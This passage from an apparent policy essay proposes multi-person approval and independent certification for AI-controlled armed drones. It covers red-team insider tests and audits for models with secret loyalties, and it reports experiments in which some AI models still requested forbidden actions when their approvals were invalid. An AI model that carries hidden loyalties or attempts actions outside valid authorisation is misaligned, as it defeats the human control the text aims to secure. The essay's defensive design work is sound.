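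Reports would go to the certifying official as well as the contracting officer because the contracting officer works for the buyer, who may not want to hear them. An OT agreement would not automatically contain the clause, so paragraph (e) of the statute would require officials to negotiate equivalent terms.

The technical specification has to be precise enough for an engineer:

> (1) The drone shall reject an order that would cause a listed effect unless the order carries valid signatures from three different approvers. (2) Each signature shall cover the mission, area, target rules, model fingerprint and expiry time. (3) The approval check shall run on hardware separate from the AI model, and a model update shall not alter the check. (4) Four credentials officers shall sign each new approver's key, and the drone shall wait seven days before accepting the key. (5) If the drone loses contact,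 it may complete only the mission that the approvers signed. (6) A tester with any two people's credentials and equipment shall be unable to cause a listed effect within seven days.

The last item turns the definition into a test that a system can fail. The buyer should also make protection against single-official control a condition of bidding. *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, distinguishes mandatory requirements, which exclude a product that fails them, from desirable features, which earn a bidder extra points. If the protection only earned points, a company could make up for its absence with a lower price.

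### How certification would work

The procedure could borrow from nuclear certification, with tests aimed at authorised insiders:

1. The contractor supplies its list of people and accounts, the design of the approval check, and records of how it built the software. Government engineers compare the list with what the delivered system really accepts.
2. Analysts work out the smallest group for each listed effect. They include people outside the command, such as the supplier's engineers and the staff of the credentials office.
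3. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, acts as a senior insider. It gets a real general's access and may give orders to the general's staff. It then tries again as an administrator, as a company executive, and as various pairs of people.
4. The red team also tests the approvers, by slipping improper orders into their normal work and recording how many they sign.
5. An independent certifier reviews the results and either signs the fingerprint of the approved software or refuses. The drones do not arm with software that lacks this signature.

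Davidson and colleagues recommend similar exercises inside AI companies, with a red team trying to insert a secret loyalty or obtain a model without safeguards under conditions as realistic as possible. This checks whether the protections work together, which separate tests could miss. A red team's failure does not prove that nobody could succeed, so the certificate should list the attacks the team tried and how long it had.

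The fourth step may reveal the most. If each of the five approvers signs half of all improper orders without reading them carefully, an improper order will get three signatures half the time, even if the cryptography works perfectly.

The certifier should not work for the command that uses the drones or the office that buys them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, is an obvious candidate, but it would need far more staff, and the President can dismiss its director. Adding a second certifier in another department, as is done for nuclear warheads, would make it harder to lower the standard quietly. The Government Accountability Office could watch the tests and report to Congress, but the Constitution probably prevents it from issuing the certificate.

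The certifier's power to sign software is also a control path. An employee who can sign software alone can approve a sabotaged version, so signing should also require three people.

The certifier does not need to repeat the full procedure for every model update. If the approval check runs on separate hardware and has not changed, testers could repeat a standard set of attacks in a day or two to confirm that the new model cannot bypass the check. A change to the approval check, the credentials or the override would require the full procedure. The Lieber Institute likewise recommends a new review when a system changes beyond a set threshold. It also recommends contracts that oblige the manufacturer to accept the review and make any required changes.

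The shorter review would not reveal whether a new model has a secret loyalty. Three approvers can stop such a model from starting an unauthorised attack, but it could still misbehave during a mission they had properly approved. The certifier would need to audit the model for secret loyalties separately, with methods that often fail.

### What researchers have built so far

The best recent experiments used office tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave AI models simulated jobs, such as paying an expense claim, in which a separate program checked the approvals before any money moved. When the approvals were invalid, two of the four models, Nemotron and Llama, still requested the forbidden action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The program blocked every request because the researchers had built it to reject invalid approvals, but the difference between what the models requested and what happened is a good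 reason to keep the approval check outside the model.

In the same experiments, a test with Llama alone found that false claims never went through while the number of dishonest signers was below the threshold and always went through once it reached the threshold, so a valid approval proves only that enough people signed. The check may also make the system less useful. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude carried out the requested action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

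Other designs are less developed or solve a different problem. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) sets out a k-of-n record for human decisions about AI agents and rejects duplicate signers, but it is meant to establish who approved something and does not by itself stop a malicious approval. As of April 2026, *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an AI agent, still listed simultaneous approval by several people as a planned feature.

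*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement for financial transactions. The AI agent holds one share of a signing key, and a user or a separate policy service holds another. If the transaction breaks a spending limit, the policy service withholds its share, so no valid signature can be made. A drone could work the same way, with the approvers holding the second share. For record-keeping, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for a shared log in which each participant can verify that no other has altered anything. A commander could still refuse to record an order, so the drone should write its own entry before it takes off.

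Access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, needs similar protection because a copy can run without the approval check. Davidson and colleagues suggest requiring several people's permission to use models without safeguards, and want this protection to hold even against senior executives. AI companies have started to do something like this. In May 2025 Anthropic announced two-party authorisation for access to its model weights. Anthropic was mainly concerned about theft by outsiders and ordinary insiders, so this may not stop a chief executive who can give orders to both parties.

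None of these experiments involved armed drones, tired officers or an enemy jamming the radio. The parts exist and several of them work, but only a field trial would show whether they work together.

### Delay, deadlock and other costs

The most serious drawback of requiring three officials' approval is delay, because a base under missile attack has only seconds to respond. The buyer can make an exception for base defense, while keeping the requirement for more dangerous uses, by letting one officer use up to 50 drones abroad against incoming missiles and aircraft near the base. The drones themselves would enforce those limits, and changing the limits would take three approvals.

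For a planned offensive, the approvers could sign in advance for an area, a set of targets and a period of 12 hours, and the commander could then act freely within those limits. Advance approval would not cover large operations that nobody planned. If an enemy armoured force breaks through and the commander needs 300 drones immediately, people could die during ten minutes of telephone calls. A higher limit in a declared war zone would help, and it would be fairly safe if the drones lack the range to reach the United States. Inside the country, where speed is much more useful to a plotter, the delay is worth accepting. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, on myctrl.tools, also tells organisations to weigh the risk of dual approval where public safety requires an immediate response.

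Officers may object that the rule breaks unity of command, the principle that one commander should be responsible for each operation. In the drone example, the approvers can only withhold consent for four kinds of effect. They cannot choose a target or move an aircraft, and the commander decides everything else. Missile crews have worked under tighter rules for decades. Still, shared approval can weaken responsibility, because each of three people may assume the other two have checked the order.

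One remedy is to have each approver check something different. A lawyer could check the legal authority, an intelligence officer the target, and a communications officer the origin of the order. If two people could fill each role, the same illustrative figures would give about a 0.09% chance of abuse and about a 97% chance of getting all three approvals. This is slightly safer than requiring any three of five approvers, but the approvals would be available less often. Dividing the checks would also make each approver much more likely to notice something wrong.

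The approvers might also block a lawful order because they are unreachable or oppose the policy. An attack on Washington could cut off all five at once, a risk the 99.1% figure doesn't include. Alternates in different cities would help, though each additional keyholder is another person who might abuse the key. For operations abroad, the buyer could copy the Minuteman system and let an order proceed after a set time if no approver objects. If the approvers refuse for political reasons, the President can replace them and wait seven days. This power protects civilian control, but it is also the rule's main weakness because a President could use it to replace approvers who refuse an unlawful order. It is hard to see how a drafter could remove that weakness without also losing the protection.

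Telling five more people about an operation would increase the risk of a leak only modestly, since planners, technicians and intelligence staff already know about it. The military might need to classify the five people's names because an enemy could try to kill or blackmail them. Congress should still know who they are so that someone outside the executive branch would notice if one were replaced.

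If the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval rule without anyone else's consent, one person can control the drones, however many approvals they normally require. The same is true if one person can use an emergency override. NIST's catalogue includes an override that leaves an audit record, but the organisation decides who may use it and when. An audit record is useful after a mistake in a hospital or a power station, but after a coup the person who used the override may control the auditors. Waivers and overrides should therefore require approval from as many people as the action they allow, except for close defence.

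The rule could also make the military more dependent on its suppliers if only the company that built the approval check understands it. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state own the software layer that authorises actions and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. The military would decide when to accept a new version, could return to an old one, and would have a reduced mode ready in case a supplier withdraws. They have not tested the design, but separating the authorisation layer from the models is sensible and would let a programme office change suppliers without rebuilding the approval check.

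Their proposal aims to keep power from companies and does not set how many officials must share it. A state-owned layer run by one administrator would satisfy the proposal but fail the test for single-official control. Allowing a return to old versions is also risky, because somebody could restore software that predates the three-person rule. The drones should not run any version whose certificate has expired, and one certified fallback version should always be available so that a supplier's departure does not ground the fleet.
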